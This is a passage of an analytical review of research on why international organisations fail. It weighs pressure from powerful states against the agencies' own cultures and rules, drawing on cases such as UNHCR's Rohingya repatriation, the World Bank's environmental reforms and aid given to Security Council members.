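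Pressure from states explains much of this as well. Western governments wanted fewer asylum seekers, poorer host countries wanted fewer refugees, and UNHCR depended on governments for money and access. Bangladesh had pledged that all returns would be voluntary, but it prevented UNHCR from interviewing refugees privately or moving freely in the camps, according to Burma Campaign UK. Dock found that Bangladesh's pressure grew as the crisis went on and that UNHCR staff came to cite it as a reason for promoting return.

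An earlier return poses a problem for the cultural explanation. More than 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in the late 1970s, and most soon went back. Dock judges that this return, too, was premature and unsafe, and that UNHCR also put its relations with the two governments first. Barnett dates the repatriation culture to the 1980s, so if Dock is right, that culture wasn't necessary for UNHCR to give way to the governments.

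However, pressure from Bangladesh does not easily explain who inside UNHCR wanted to hurry. The staff in Bangladesh dealt with its government every day, but Dock found that field staff raised concerns and that headquarters in Geneva overrode them. In August 1993 a survey for UNHCR by Robert Cooper, a British diplomat, had also warned Geneva that the persecution would resume after the refugees returned. Donors may have been pressing Geneva to hurry, but at least one of them passed on the opposite concern. According to a minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995), the British government drew UNHCR's attention to MSF's report that year. This is only weak evidence against donor pressure, since a donor gives up nothing by passing on a report.

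It is probable that Bangladesh's pressure determined how soon the refugees went back, while UNHCR's culture made it promote a return that it might have criticised. No reform of UNHCR could have changed Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law, which had left most Rohingya stateless. *Unwelcomed?* (Faulkner and Schiffer, 2019) connects that statelessness with their involuntary return. Bangladesh was not a great power, but it had leverage because it controlled access to the camps, as almost any host state can.

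### Staff who pursue budgets and influence

Economists such as Roland Vaubel offer a less cultural explanation, known as public choice. It assumes that officials, like other people, look after their own interests, and that these include larger budgets, more staff and more influence. Officials can pursue these interests at the expense of member states because the states find it hard to see what officials are doing. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the member states) hires an agent (the secretariat) that knows more about the work than the principal does.

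Suppose an agency wastes $50 million a year and a $5 million audit would stop the waste. A member that pays 2% of the budget would save only $1 million, so it has no reason to pay for the whole audit itself. A member that pays 20% would save $10 million and might pay for it. All the members would gain by sharing the cost, but each would rather let the others pay. A great power is therefore often the only member with a strong reason to supervise the staff, and it may use that position to ask for other things.

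Barnett and Finnemore agree that staff care about money and territory but doubt that they care about nothing else. They note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed their own organisations' expansion, which staff seeking bigger budgets should have welcomed. They also think that principal-agent theory needs a better account of what staff want. A doctor's career doesn't depend on any particular patient, but states create an agency and write its mission, so it is less obvious where its staff would get goals of their own.

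The two accounts also imply different remedies. If staff are taking advantage of poor supervision, members should watch them more closely, but more reporting could make things worse when staff already care too much about procedure. *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, a study of foreign aid agencies, supports this concern. It finds that tight management control of field staff harms performance, especially in unpredictable places, and that politicians who constrain an agency to improve it may make it worse.

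### Environmental reform at the World Bank

The World Bank is a useful test because its largest shareholder, the United States, wanted it to change. In the 1980s the Bank financed a highway through the Amazon rainforest in Rondônia, Brazil. Settlers followed the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people. This and other disasters led environmental groups to protest and the US Congress to demand reform.

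*Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) argues that member states can regain control of a wayward agency by choosing its staff, monitoring it, adding procedural checks and rewriting its contracts. Nielson and Tierney classified the World Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 as traditional, agricultural, financial, social or environmental. Traditional loans, mainly for infrastructure such as roads and dams, made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998, social and environmental projects were the most common kinds, according to BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*. Lending improved significantly after 1985 and 1992, when congressional leaders threatened to withhold money.

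The timing fits, but Congress was not the only influence. Environmental groups were campaigning against the Bank throughout this period, and governments held the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. With only two turning points, it is hard to separate the effect of a threat to the budget from that of a broader change of opinion.

Gutner (2005), in *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, examines why the World Bank's environmental performance remained uneven after many reforms. Gutner blames "antinomic delegation", in which states give an agency conflicting or complex tasks that are hard to build into its routines. A loan officer, for example, may have to keep lending to a government that wants a dam while making sure the dam does no harm. The Bank is also both an agent of its member states and a principal to the borrowing governments that carry out its projects, which it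 has trouble supervising.

Gutner also criticised Nielson and Tierney's methods and data and questioned how new their model was. Nielson and Tierney (2005) defended their work in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* and noted that Gutner too favoured principal-agent theory. Both sides think that members' instructions matter, but they disagree over whether members got what they asked for.

Much of the difference comes from what each side measured. Nielson and Tierney counted the kinds of loans the Bank approved, while Gutner was interested in what happened afterwards. A bank can approve many more environmental loans and still carry them out badly, and the damage a road loan does depends on how carefully its managers plan it. On the scale Gutner and Thompson later proposed, loan approvals are close to the narrow tasks and healthier forests are at the far end.

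Other evidence supports Gutner on implementation. The Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* notes that the banks' staff often carried out environmental assessments on a "parallel track", separate from decisions about project design. It also credits the reforms with making the banks more aware of the environment. But Buchanan et al. (2018) found little empirical evidence on how Bank projects had affected the environment since stricter safeguards arrived in the late 1990s. Pressure from a great power thus seems to have changed what the Bank financed, but its effect on the environment is much less clear.

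This case is mixed evidence on whether member states cause agencies to fail. Their power to withhold money, which can cripple an agency, helped here to correct one. But if Gutner is right, members who blamed the staff for slow progress were partly responsible for it, because they had never decided how much development they would give up for the environment.

### Why only some secretariats go wrong

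The cultural and economic accounts both have trouble explaining why one agency fails and another does well, because every secretariat has rules, specialists and staff who would like a bigger budget. Gutner and Thompson argue that reformers can't improve agencies systematically until they know why some perform better than others. A study of a single agency can show how a failure happened, but not how often the same habits do no harm elsewhere.

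The choice of cases makes this worse. Researchers interested in pathology tend to study disasters such as Bosnia and Rwanda. If they looked only at failures, they would find rigid procedures in nearly all of them, but successful agencies might have equally rigid procedures. Inspectors and vaccination teams need strict routines, and Barnett and Finnemore themselves say that an organisation's culture can produce good behaviour as well as bad.

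Researchers could answer the objection by measuring Barnett and Finnemore's three conditions across many agencies. An agency with a vague mission, little feedback and a staff drawn from one profession should do worse than one with a clear task and visible results. Public choice theory similarly predicts that agencies should waste more when no single member pays enough of the budget to bother supervising them. Both predictions could turn out to be false, because neither follows simply from an agency being a bureaucracy. Lall's comparison of the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization shows that similar agencies can perform very differently. Determining whether autonomy from states generally helps or harms performance requires statistical evidence.

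### Telling a secretariat's fault from learned caution

A secretariat may be cautious out of bad habit, or because it has learned what happens to staff who upset a powerful member. The order of events can help distinguish the two. If staff learned caution from pressure, there should be records of a state punishing or threatening the agency, or one like it, before they changed their behaviour. If the caution came first, pressure is a poor explanation for how it began.

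Researchers can also compare cases that matter to an important state with cases that do not, as in the test of Stone's theory. For UNHCR, they would compare many refugee returns and record how hard the host state and the donors pushed for each one. If UNHCR neglected refugees' consent even when the host was not pressing for return, the agency probably had an internal problem.

Blame also depends on what the staff told member states. If officials proposed firm action and the members refused, most of the blame belongs to the members. The secretariat looks more at fault if officials had the information and never passed it on, but their silence is hard to interpret because staff may not propose what they expect members to reject. Internal memos can sometimes settle this by showing whether officials discussed firmer action and why they dropped it.

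MSF, which has no member states, publicly criticised the Rohingya return in May 1995. By August its French section, which had opened an office in Myanmar in March, had switched to what MSF's own timeline calls "soft diplomacy". If the section became quieter to protect its access, then an organisation can become cautious without UNHCR's culture or donors. Even so, MSF had already criticised the return publicly, which UNHCR had not done.

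The best evidence would come from a secretariat that changed its conduct while the pressure on it stayed the same. UNHCR came close to this after 2017, when Myanmar's army drove about 745,000 more Rohingya into Bangladesh. The two governments agreed on repatriation within months, but UNHCR insisted that refugees choose freely whether to return and said conditions in Myanmar were not yet suitable. By 2020, two attempts to begin returns had sent nobody back (Dock 2020). The host, the refugees and the country of origin were the same as in the 1990s, which suggests that UNHCR's earlier conduct was at least partly its own choice. But the crisis was also getting more international attention, and Bangladesh had again committed itself to voluntary return, so UNHCR may have found it easier to be firm.

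## Statistical comparisons of performance across agencies

A case study such as the one on the Rohingya can show that a secretariat gave way to pressure, but not whether agencies usually do better when states leave them alone. Theories that attribute failure to the secretariat predict that agencies left alone will do worse. In 2017 Lall tested that prediction on 53 organisations and found the opposite. Other researchers have compared agencies by how many decisions they make and how long they last. Their results suggest that written rules have an effect, though often a modest one. These studies are less informative about great powers, because the data rarely record which state interfered.

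### How Lall measured performance and autonomy

Lall's performance data come from five donor governments' reviews of the organisations they fund. Britain and Australia each rated 41 organisations, the Netherlands 31, Sweden 23 and Denmark 17. The British and Australian reviews score each organisation on six criteria, including its results, cost control and openness. Lall merged the scores from each review into a single index, except for Denmark's, which gave only an overall mark.

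Lall scored each organisation's formal and actual autonomy using the same six questions. Three were about whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. One was about whether a majority can outvote a minority. The other two were about whether the organisation receives money from donors other than states and whether it earns any of its own, for example from interest or sales. Lall took the answers for formal autonomy from treaties and rules of procedure, and those for actual autonomy from a survey of the heads of all 53 organisations and from the accounts.

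The scores for formal and actual autonomy are only weakly correlated (r = 0.35), with formal autonomy accounting for about 12% of the variation in actual autonomy. Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant, which is puzzling because a correlation of that size normally would be in a sample of 53.

Some of the mismatch between formal and actual scores may come from the scoring method. For funding, the formal score depends on whether the rules allow outside income, while the actual score depends on how much the organisation receives. An organisation that is allowed to accept private donations but attracts few will therefore show a gap even if no state has broken a rule.

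### Actual autonomy and performance

Lall then estimated how much an organisation's rating rises with each extra point of autonomy, allowing for its age, its staff numbers and whether it has field offices. The table gives his estimates. An asterisk marks those significant at the 1% level, which means chance alone would rarely produce them.

| Ratings used | Organisations | Actual autonomy | Formal autonomy |
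| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 41 | 1.070* | 0.137 |
| Australia | 41 | 1.210* | 0.167 |
| Sweden | 23 | 0.685* | 0.034 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 0.557* | −0.043 |
| Denmark | 17 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| Average of all five | 53 | 0.111* | 0.018 |

The last row uses a scale from 0 to 1, so its figures look smaller than the others. On that scale, an organisation with one more point of actual autonomy has a rating about 0.11 higher. The Danish ratings show no significant effect, but they don't contradict the rest. They cover only 17 organisations, and their margin of error is wide enough to include the Dutch and Swedish figures.

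Formal autonomy has no statistically significant effect in any row, but in the last row the margin of error extends to about 0.06, more than half the effect of actual autonomy. Lall's data therefore rule out that formal autonomy is as valuable as actual autonomy, but it could still have a smaller benefit worth negotiating for.

### Why written independence does not last

Lall's explanation starts from the time-inconsistency problem, in which states' aims change once an agency exists. Governments face a similar problem at home with inflation, and economists usually recommend handing monetary policy to an independent central bank. This remedy works less well between states because nobody can enforce the agency's independence. Founding states also misjudge how much control they will later want. Amending a treaty usually takes a large majority, so they tend to break the rules informally instead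 of changing them.

Lall also disputes the theory that self-interested staff are the main danger. Officials who want a bigger budget or more influence usually have to persuade governments that their agency works well, so their ambitions push them towards good performance more often than the theory assumes. Many also choose the job because they believe in the agency's purpose.

If rules do not protect an agency, something else must explain why some have more freedom than others. Lall finds two protections.

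- **Alliances with outside partners.** Charities, companies and other agencies can lobby governments at home, publicise the harm that interference does and contribute money. Lall expects them to help only if they do real work with the agency, share its aims and have large resources compared with its own.
- **Technical complexity.** When drafting a policy takes years of specialised training, government delegates find it hard to propose alternatives or to foresee which countries will lose. The agency can also sell its expertise.

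Both are associated with significantly more actual autonomy in his data, even after he controls for formal autonomy. This limits what designers can do, since a treaty can permit partnerships but cannot create partners with money and a reason to fight for the agency. It also reverses the advice that follows from public choice theory, which treats expertise that outsiders cannot check as a source of waste.

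### Two food agencies

In his main case study, Lall explains why the World Food Programme (WFP) has much better ratings than the otherwise similar Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

Governments gave the FAO considerable freedom on paper when they founded it in 1945. Its constitution requires the director-general to draft the work programme and budget, and allows members to decide most questions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main policies. Members nearly always decide by consensus, even on the size of the budget, for which the constitution requires a two-thirds vote. Gould, who documented the spread of consensus across organisations, argues that it makes decision-making more opaque.

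This gave the large food exporters, above all the United States, a way to protect their sales. They vetoed a 1946 plan for a World Food Board, which would have kept a global emergency reserve, because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they obtained guidelines to stop food aid from replacing commercial imports. After decolonisation, poorer countries gained influence and demanded more food aid and field programmes. The rich countries resisted, partly by delaying or withholding contributions, and Lall thinks the resulting deadlock has largely lasted.

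The WFP, which the UN and the FAO set up in 1962, also has considerable formal freedom, but has kept it in practice. Its staff write the plans and the budget, and its board approves most of what they propose. During the Cold War, the WFP ran projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite American opposition. Lall mentions in a footnote that the United States usually didn't block consensus on these projects because it expected to lose a majority vote.

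That footnote is some of the best evidence for institutional design in the article. The WFP's rules call for a vote when consensus fails, and its board does vote on sensitive questions. The United States, its most powerful member, seems to have given way because the others could outvote it and probably would. The FAO also has majority voting, but its members do not use it. So a voting rule was not enough to protect an agency, but without one the WFP would have had much less leverage over the United States. It is less clear that Washington would have accepted defeat on something that mattered more to it than food aid.

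The WFP also has far stronger allies. It works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, and its partners spend 82 times as much as it does. The FAO's partners spend seven times as much as the FAO, and Lall classes 58% of its partnerships as purely symbolic. A WFP official told Lall that pressure from charities such as CARE and Save the Children had helped reverse American opposition to buying food near where people need it. The United States had preferred the older system, in which donors shipped their own surpluses.

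However, the comparison is weaker than it looks because Lall judges the two agencies by different standards. He judges the WFP largely by the food it delivers, which reached an average of 97 million people a year over a decade. He judges the FAO partly by the number of undernourished people in the world, which had barely changed in forty years and would not reflect well on the WFP either. On Gutner and Thompson's scale, he is comparing one agency's output with the other's effect on a global problem.

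The cost figures have a similar weakness. Administration took about a fifth of the FAO's spending for most of its history and 7% of the WFP's. But an agency that buys and ships millions of tonnes of food will spend a small share of its budget on administration even if its managers are mediocre. Outside money doesn't explain much of the difference in freedom either, because non-state sources provided 15% of contributions to the WFP and 12% to the FAO.

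### The 2023 book and its reviewers

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extends the analysis to 54 institutions and adds a sixth set of ratings, from MOPAN, a network of 18 donor countries. It also adds a third food agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which has nearly universal membership and, like the other two, is based in Rome. The Fund ranks ninth, close to the WFP in 11th place and far above the FAO in 44th. This strengthens the original comparison a little, because the Fund finances farming projects and does not run a huge delivery operation, so a high rating evidently does not depend on running one.

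Among global health bodies, the book's chart of average ratings ranks the vaccine alliance Gavi third, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria tenth, UNAIDS 25th and WHO 43rd. Here too, the better-rated bodies have narrower jobs with results that are easier to count. Gavi can report how many children it has helped to immunise, whereas much of WHO's work consists of advice, standards and surveillance. Hard problems and broad mandates could explain part of this ranking even if all four bodies faced the same interference.

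The theory also changes slightly between the article and the book. Lall shifts his emphasis from technical complexity to tasks that are costly for states to monitor. He also puts more emphasis on great powers, arguing that formal rules offer little protection against self-interested interference, "particularly by powerful states".

In a review essay on the book, Mansfield points out that the theory leaves open why governments and others keep supporting agencies that perform poorly, how anyone can fix those agencies, and how the backlash against globalisation affects agencies. He adds that even successful agencies can have harmful side effects. The question of how to fix agencies is a serious one for reformers because, if interference is the cause of poor performance, the states that would have to approve a remedy are the ones interfering.

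### How far the ratings can be trusted

The sample covers only some kinds of international agency. More than three-quarters of Lall's original 53 organisations work on economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, because those are the ones aid ministries fund. The larger sample in the book also omits the IAEA. What protects an aid agency, which asks most of its members for money, may not protect an inspection agency, which asks them to open sensitive sites.

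The ratings may also reflect what donors want, because all five governments that produced them are rich donors. Lall replies that the five sets of ratings agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.49. They also have an average correlation of 0.44 with MOPAN's surveys, which include views from developing countries. But all five governments used MOPAN's surveys to compile their ratings, so part of this agreement comes from that shared source.

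Good performance may also lead to autonomy, since states have less reason to interfere with an agency that is doing well and may reward it with more freedom. Lall's definition of autonomy makes cause and effect hard to separate, because it refers to what an organisation can do "in the absence of interference from states". A high score partly reflects the fact that states have not interfered, but it cannot show why. The survey's timing also cannot show that autonomy came first, because Lall began it in September 2013, after Britain and Australia had published their ratings.

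Lall tries to deal with this by using instrumental variables to isolate the part of autonomy that comes from technical complexity, which he assumes good performance cannot have produced. He still finds a positive effect. But the method works only if complexity affects performance only through autonomy, and Lall acknowledges that nobody can test this directly. One of his measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with a graduate qualification in the agency's field, and such managers would probably run an agency better whatever its member states did.

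The evidence on great powers is weaker still. Lall's results did not change when he controlled for how far the strongest member outweighs the rest, so unequal power among members is unlikely to explain the link between autonomy and performance. This does not show whose interference does the damage, because he surveyed agency heads about what their staff do, not about which governments stop them. The FAO's history suggests that great powers are not solely responsible, since poorer members also pushed the agency toward their own goals.

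Some of the best-rated institutions give powerful states a privileged position. The World Bank ranks first of the 54, the Asian Development Bank fourth and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development sixth. Lall notes that the European bank reserves board seats for major donors and weights members' votes. Donors may give high marks to institutions they control. It is also possible that a powerful member with a secure formal role has less need to interfere informally, which is close to Stone's view of how agencies retain their leading states.

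### Voting rules and the number of decisions

Lall found little benefit from formal rules in general, but specific rules could still matter for specific kinds of failure. In *Decision-making in international organizations: institutional design and performance*, Sommerer and colleagues (2022) studied one kind, the failure to make decisions. They counted tens of thousands of decisions by the main governing bodies of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. The EU makes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so they compared each organisation with its own past. Their short-term index uses the previous three years as its baseline, and their long-term index uses all earlier years.

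They found that organisations with more majority voting increased their output more in the long run, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.561. One example was the EU's Lisbon Treaty of 2009, which extended majority voting. Their model predicted a rise of 0.05 in the long-term index, and the actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 decisions. Letting charities, companies and experts take part had no clear effect by itself, but it was associated with more decisions where majority voting was common and fewer where every state kept a veto.

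Delegating more authority to independent bodies had the opposite of the expected effect, with a significant long-run coefficient of −0.582. As an example of the short-term effect, the model predicts that the Whaling Commission, which passed six resolutions in 1991, would have passed four with considerably more delegation.

This seems to contradict Lall, but the two studies measure different things. Sommerer and colleagues use formal rules and count what governments decide together, while Lall uses actual practice and donors' opinions of the whole organisation. A secretariat with more authority might settle matters that governments used to vote on, but Sommerer and colleagues tested for this and found little sign of it. They think it more likely that governments spend time watching the bodies they have empowered.

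The result on majority voting is useful to designers but not very robust. It is no longer significant without adjustments for events that affected all organisations in a given year, such as the 2009 economic crisis. It also disappears in comparisons of organisations with one another as well as with their own past. Counting decisions also gives an empty resolution the same weight as a demanding commitment. As Downs and colleagues would point out, members may agree more often because the decisions require less of them.

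The study also measures power by whether an organisation has a single dominant member state. This had no significant effect, but that is weak evidence against the obstruction theory because the main models estimate effects from changes within each organisation. An agency that the United States dominated throughout the period contributes nothing to that estimate.

One of the researchers' examples is stronger evidence for the obstruction theory than their statistics are against it. They note that the UN Security Council became more productive in the 1990s because the great powers vetoed fewer proposals after the Cold War. This is the kind of comparison the obstruction theory calls for, because the permanent members kept the same vetoes while their interests changed, and the Council's productivity changed with those interests.

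### Which agencies survive

An agency that its members abandon has failed in the most obvious sense, and the date it closed is easier to establish than a performance rating. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) tracks 150 organisations founded since 1815. By 2014, 36 had closed outright, 16 had been replaced by new organisations, nine had been absorbed by existing ones, and 89 still existed. The paper uses a survival model, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of closure in a given year.

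In the full model for the years since 1945, organisations with a large secretariat, defined as one with more than 50 staff, had about one-ninth the risk of dying in a given year that smaller ones had (coefficient −2.22). Treaty terms meant to help organisations adapt, such as withdrawal clauses and amendment procedures, had no significant effect. Neither did wars between members, economic decline or the distribution of power.

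Organisations that used majority voting faced a higher risk of death in their first years, but after about ten years their risk fell below that of organisations that required consensus. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions take time to settle. Of the 60 organisations with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of about 15.

They describe several ways staff might keep an organisation alive. For example, when the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more. Staff can also help members reach compromises or find the organisation a new purpose when the old one loses importance.

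But an organisation's secure position may explain its large staff, rather than the reverse. Great powers give large staffs to organisations they value, and they are unlikely to close those organisations. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and claim only that size and survival are correlated. The data may also exaggerate the correlation. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Where the literature did not suggest a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra classed the organisation as small. An obscure organisation that left few records could therefore be counted as both small and failed.

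Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist, and great powers contributed to the end of at least three. The League of Nations ended with the Second World War and the Rhineland Commission with German rearmament. Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, ended with the Cold War. Debre and Dijkstra take these cases as proof of how much pressure it takes to end a large organisation. The cases also show that even a large secretariat offers little protection when the political order sustaining it collapses.

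*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) puts more weight on such upheavals. Of 561 organisations created between 1815 and 2006, 216 no longer existed by 2016. Death rates peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, and were next highest in the 1910s and 1990s, the decades of the First World War and the end of the Cold War. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards. This fits the obstruction theory, since states have more at stake in security, though some alliances end because the threat has gone.

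The two studies can be reconciled. Upheavals may be the usual reason organisations end, while size and structure determine which ones are vulnerable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that new organisations and those with few members or weak central structures were the most likely to end.

Survival is a low standard of performance. The FAO has lasted since 1945 despite having some of the worst ratings in Lall's data. A great power may prefer to keep an inconvenient agency weak because closing it would be more trouble, and that kind of obstruction would not show up in survival figures.

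### Environmental agreements and hard problems

Donor ratings, decision counts and survival do not show whether the underlying problem improved. Research on environmental agreements addresses this more directly, and treats the difficulty of the problem as a separate possible cause of failure. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles and colleagues compared 14 international arrangements, most of them environmental. They called a problem "malign" when states' interests clashed and "benign" when they largely coincided. They then assessed how well equipped each arrangement was to solve its problem, based on its rules, the distribution of power among its members and the skill of its leaders.

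Malign problems were harder to solve, but some arrangements for dealing with them succeeded. The treaties to protect the ozone layer are the best-known example. Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young (2011) later compared findings from this project with those from a second database of environmental agreements. They concluded that such agreements make a difference, and that power, decision rules and knowledge of the problem all help explain how much.

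This makes it hard to treat design and power as competing explanations. A voting rule may help when powerful members mildly dislike a measure, but it may have no effect when they are determined to stop it. The scores depend heavily on experts' judgements about what would have happened without an agreement, so they are less reliable than they look. Many of these agreements have only a small secretariat, so they provide limited evidence about large agencies.

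### The problem of who chooses the rules

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because states choose their agencies' rules. If agencies with vetoes perform badly, the cause could be the vetoes or the unequal power among founders, which Daßler and colleagues linked to vetoes.

In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the design of general-purpose organisations, which cover many subjects, is related to the mix of democracies and autocracies among their members. They found no such relationship in organisations with a specific task. For agencies like the IAEA or WHO, this removes one possible confounder, though not the influence of unequal power.

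An experiment can separate the effects of an organisation's rules from those of great-power support. In *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs' Ability to Deal with Challenges*, Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer surveyed experts using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose features vary at random. An organisation with majority voting is therefore no more likely than any other to have friendly great powers among its members. But the method measures only what experts believe would happen, and they formed those beliefs by watching real organisations, where rules and power are as hard to separate as they are in the statistics.

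## Statistical studies of loans, earmarked funds and withheld dues

The election rules of the UN Security Council create something closer to a real experiment. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold five of the Council's fifteen seats permanently, and the other ten go to elected countries that must step down after two years. A developing country that wins one of these seats becomes more useful to the great powers because it now votes on sanctions and the use of force, but the seat doesn't make it poorer or deeper in debt. If aid agencies and lenders treat it better only during those two years, the reason is probably political.

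### A temporary seat as a near-experiment

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this reasoning to study American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. Countries do not win seats at random. Regional groups nominate them, the General Assembly has to approve them by a two-thirds vote, and Brazil serves far more often than Paraguay. Kuziemko and Werker therefore compared each country with itself in other years. They also relied on the fact that a member cannot put off its departure by standing for immediate re-election, and that no country can time its term to coincide with a crisis, because campaigns for seats begin years in advance. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be on the Council when the United States sought support for invading Iraq.

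Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, peaked in the second year of its term and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. This timing counts against two explanations other than vote buying. If membership brought more aid by drawing attention to a country's needs, aid should have stayed high after the country left the Council. If countries won both seats and aid because they were becoming better connected, aid should have started rising before the election.

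On average, a Security Council seat raised a country's American aid by 59%, or about $16 million a year. This average is only weakly significant, partly because it combines very different years. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest group of years and nearly 170% more in the busiest. Members also get more publicity in busy years, so this comparison alone does not rule out the possibility that attention brings the aid. Attention is a weaker explanation for the quick drop in aid after a member leaves the Council.

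The results for UN aid are more relevant to international agencies, because the Security Council does not control the agencies that distribute it. UN aid to Council members rose by an average of 8%, which was not statistically significant, but by 53% in the busiest years. UNICEF, the children's fund, whose heads had all been American since 1947, was the only one of the five largest UN aid agencies to show a significant increase, of 63% in those years.

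The World Food Programme showed no such effect, which would fit Lall's view that it is unusually well protected from interference. However, the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it differs from UNICEF. The margins of error for the World Food Programme, UNHCR and the UN Development Programme all include an effect as large as UNICEF's.

### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, looked for the same pattern in IMF lending to 197 countries between 1951 and 2004. Countries with a temporary seat were in an IMF programme 34% of the time, compared with 28% for other countries. This gap shrank to about four percentage points once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, but it remained significant. Among low- and middle-income countries, which are more likely to want a loan, the gap was more than ten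 points. Participation was not unusually high in the years just before or after a term.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland give three reasons why the great powers would buy votes through the IMF when they could use their own aid. A loan from an international agency hides the bargain from the public in both countries. The IMF's other members share the cost. The Fund also pays in instalments, so its main shareholders can hold up the next one if a government votes against their wishes. They cite a journalist's account of Zimbabwe, which was on the UN Security Council in 1992. After Zimbabwe failed to support one resolution against Iraq, the IMF reportedly threatened it with new loan conditions, and it then supported eleven others.

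Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found in *Development aid and international politics* that temporary members also received more World Bank projects. The table summarizes these results.

| Source of money | Average effect of a seat | Effect in the busiest years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American aid | 59% more | Nearly 170% more |
| UN development aid | 8% more (not significant) | 53% more |
| UNICEF aid | — | 63% more |
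| IMF programmes | In a programme 34% of the time, against 28% | No significant extra effect |
| World Bank projects | 10–25% more projects | — |

Neither the IMF nor the World Bank made larger loans to Council members. Politics seems to affect whether a country gets a loan and, at the IMF, the terms as well, since members' programmes had fewer conditions. The conditions are a better sign of capture than the number of loans. A country on the Council might apply for more loans for its own reasons, but its economy is unlikely to need less reform while it has a seat.

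Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland tested whether a seat mattered more in busy years and found no significant difference, so the evidence on the IMF lacks one of the most persuasive parts of the aid study. They argue that shareholders use loans to put members under an obligation before an important vote comes up. That would explain the result, and also why only the first year of a term had a significant effect in one of their tests. But a theory that predicts favours in both quiet and busy years is harder to test than one that predicts them only when votes are valuable.

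### Whether political favours spoil projects

The working paper *The costs of favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues 2010) tests whether World Bank projects do worse when powerful members influence which countries get loans. The Bank rates its projects after they finish, and an independent unit audited about 35% of those rated between 1975 and 2006. The paper uses ratings from a database of more than 8,000 projects, about 73% of them rated satisfactory. Projects approved while a country sat on the Security Council did about as well as others. So did projects for countries with a seat on the Bank's own executive board, although earlier research had found that such countries received around double the funding.

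The exception was countries already in financial trouble. When short-term debt exceeded about 20% of a country's total debt, projects approved during its Council term were significantly less likely to succeed. At 40%, the chance of a satisfactory rating was about 16 percentage points lower. The researchers found a similar effect in countries whose yearly debt payments exceeded 13% of national income. Results were also worse during the Cold War, but that finding disappeared in several checks. The version published in 2013 reports harm only where debt was excessive.

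The overall finding is less reassuring than it seems. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues estimate that only about a tenth of the projects approved during a Council term were approved for political reasons. If the success rate of those projects were 20 percentage points lower than that of the rest, the average for all projects approved during the term would fall by only two points, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The Bank might also set easier goals for political projects, in which case the ratings would understate the harm.

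By the same arithmetic, if a tenth of the indebted countries' projects were political and every one of those failed, the average success rate would drop by only about seven points, less than half the 16-point drop observed. This suggests that, unless favours are much more common in indebted countries, a Council seat also affected projects that the Bank would have approved anyway. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues found no sign that indebted members received more extra projects than other members. They think it more likely that governments short of money ask for different kinds of projects and put less effort into them, because they expect the Bank to be lenient.

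### Evidence of capture but not of blocking

These studies come close to testing the obstruction theory, because a great power's interests change while an agency's rules stay the same. Their results fit Stone's theory of informal governance. They are good evidence that powerful members sometimes capture the agencies they fund, but weaker evidence that capture makes agencies fail, because the IMF and the World Bank kept lending and most of the favoured projects did no worse than others.

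The evidence from UNICEF also has a more innocent interpretation. Donors contribute to UNICEF voluntarily and often choose where their money goes. The United States may therefore have been pursuing its foreign policy with its own contributions, and Kuziemko and Werker caution that their results do not show it using other donors' money. UNICEF would still be an instrument of American policy, but other members would have less reason to object.

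None of these studies can show how often great powers stop an agency from acting, because the data cover only loans and grants that agencies made and omit those that were blocked. Studies of Security Council decisions face the same problem. As Kuziemko and Werker point out, countries usually know how a vote will go before it happens, and the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. A count of failed resolutions would therefore omit it.

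Some individual cases look like punishment. In 1990 Yemen voted against the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The American secretary of state, James Baker, sent Yemen's ambassador a note calling this the most expensive vote he had ever cast, and the United States cut off its $70 million in aid. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland add that Yemen got no IMF programme for six years despite desperately needing one. Cuba also opposed the United States over the Gulf War, but it had left the IMF in 1964 and had no loans to lose. To show that Yemen's case was typical, a researcher would need a list of loans that staff wanted to make and shareholders stopped.

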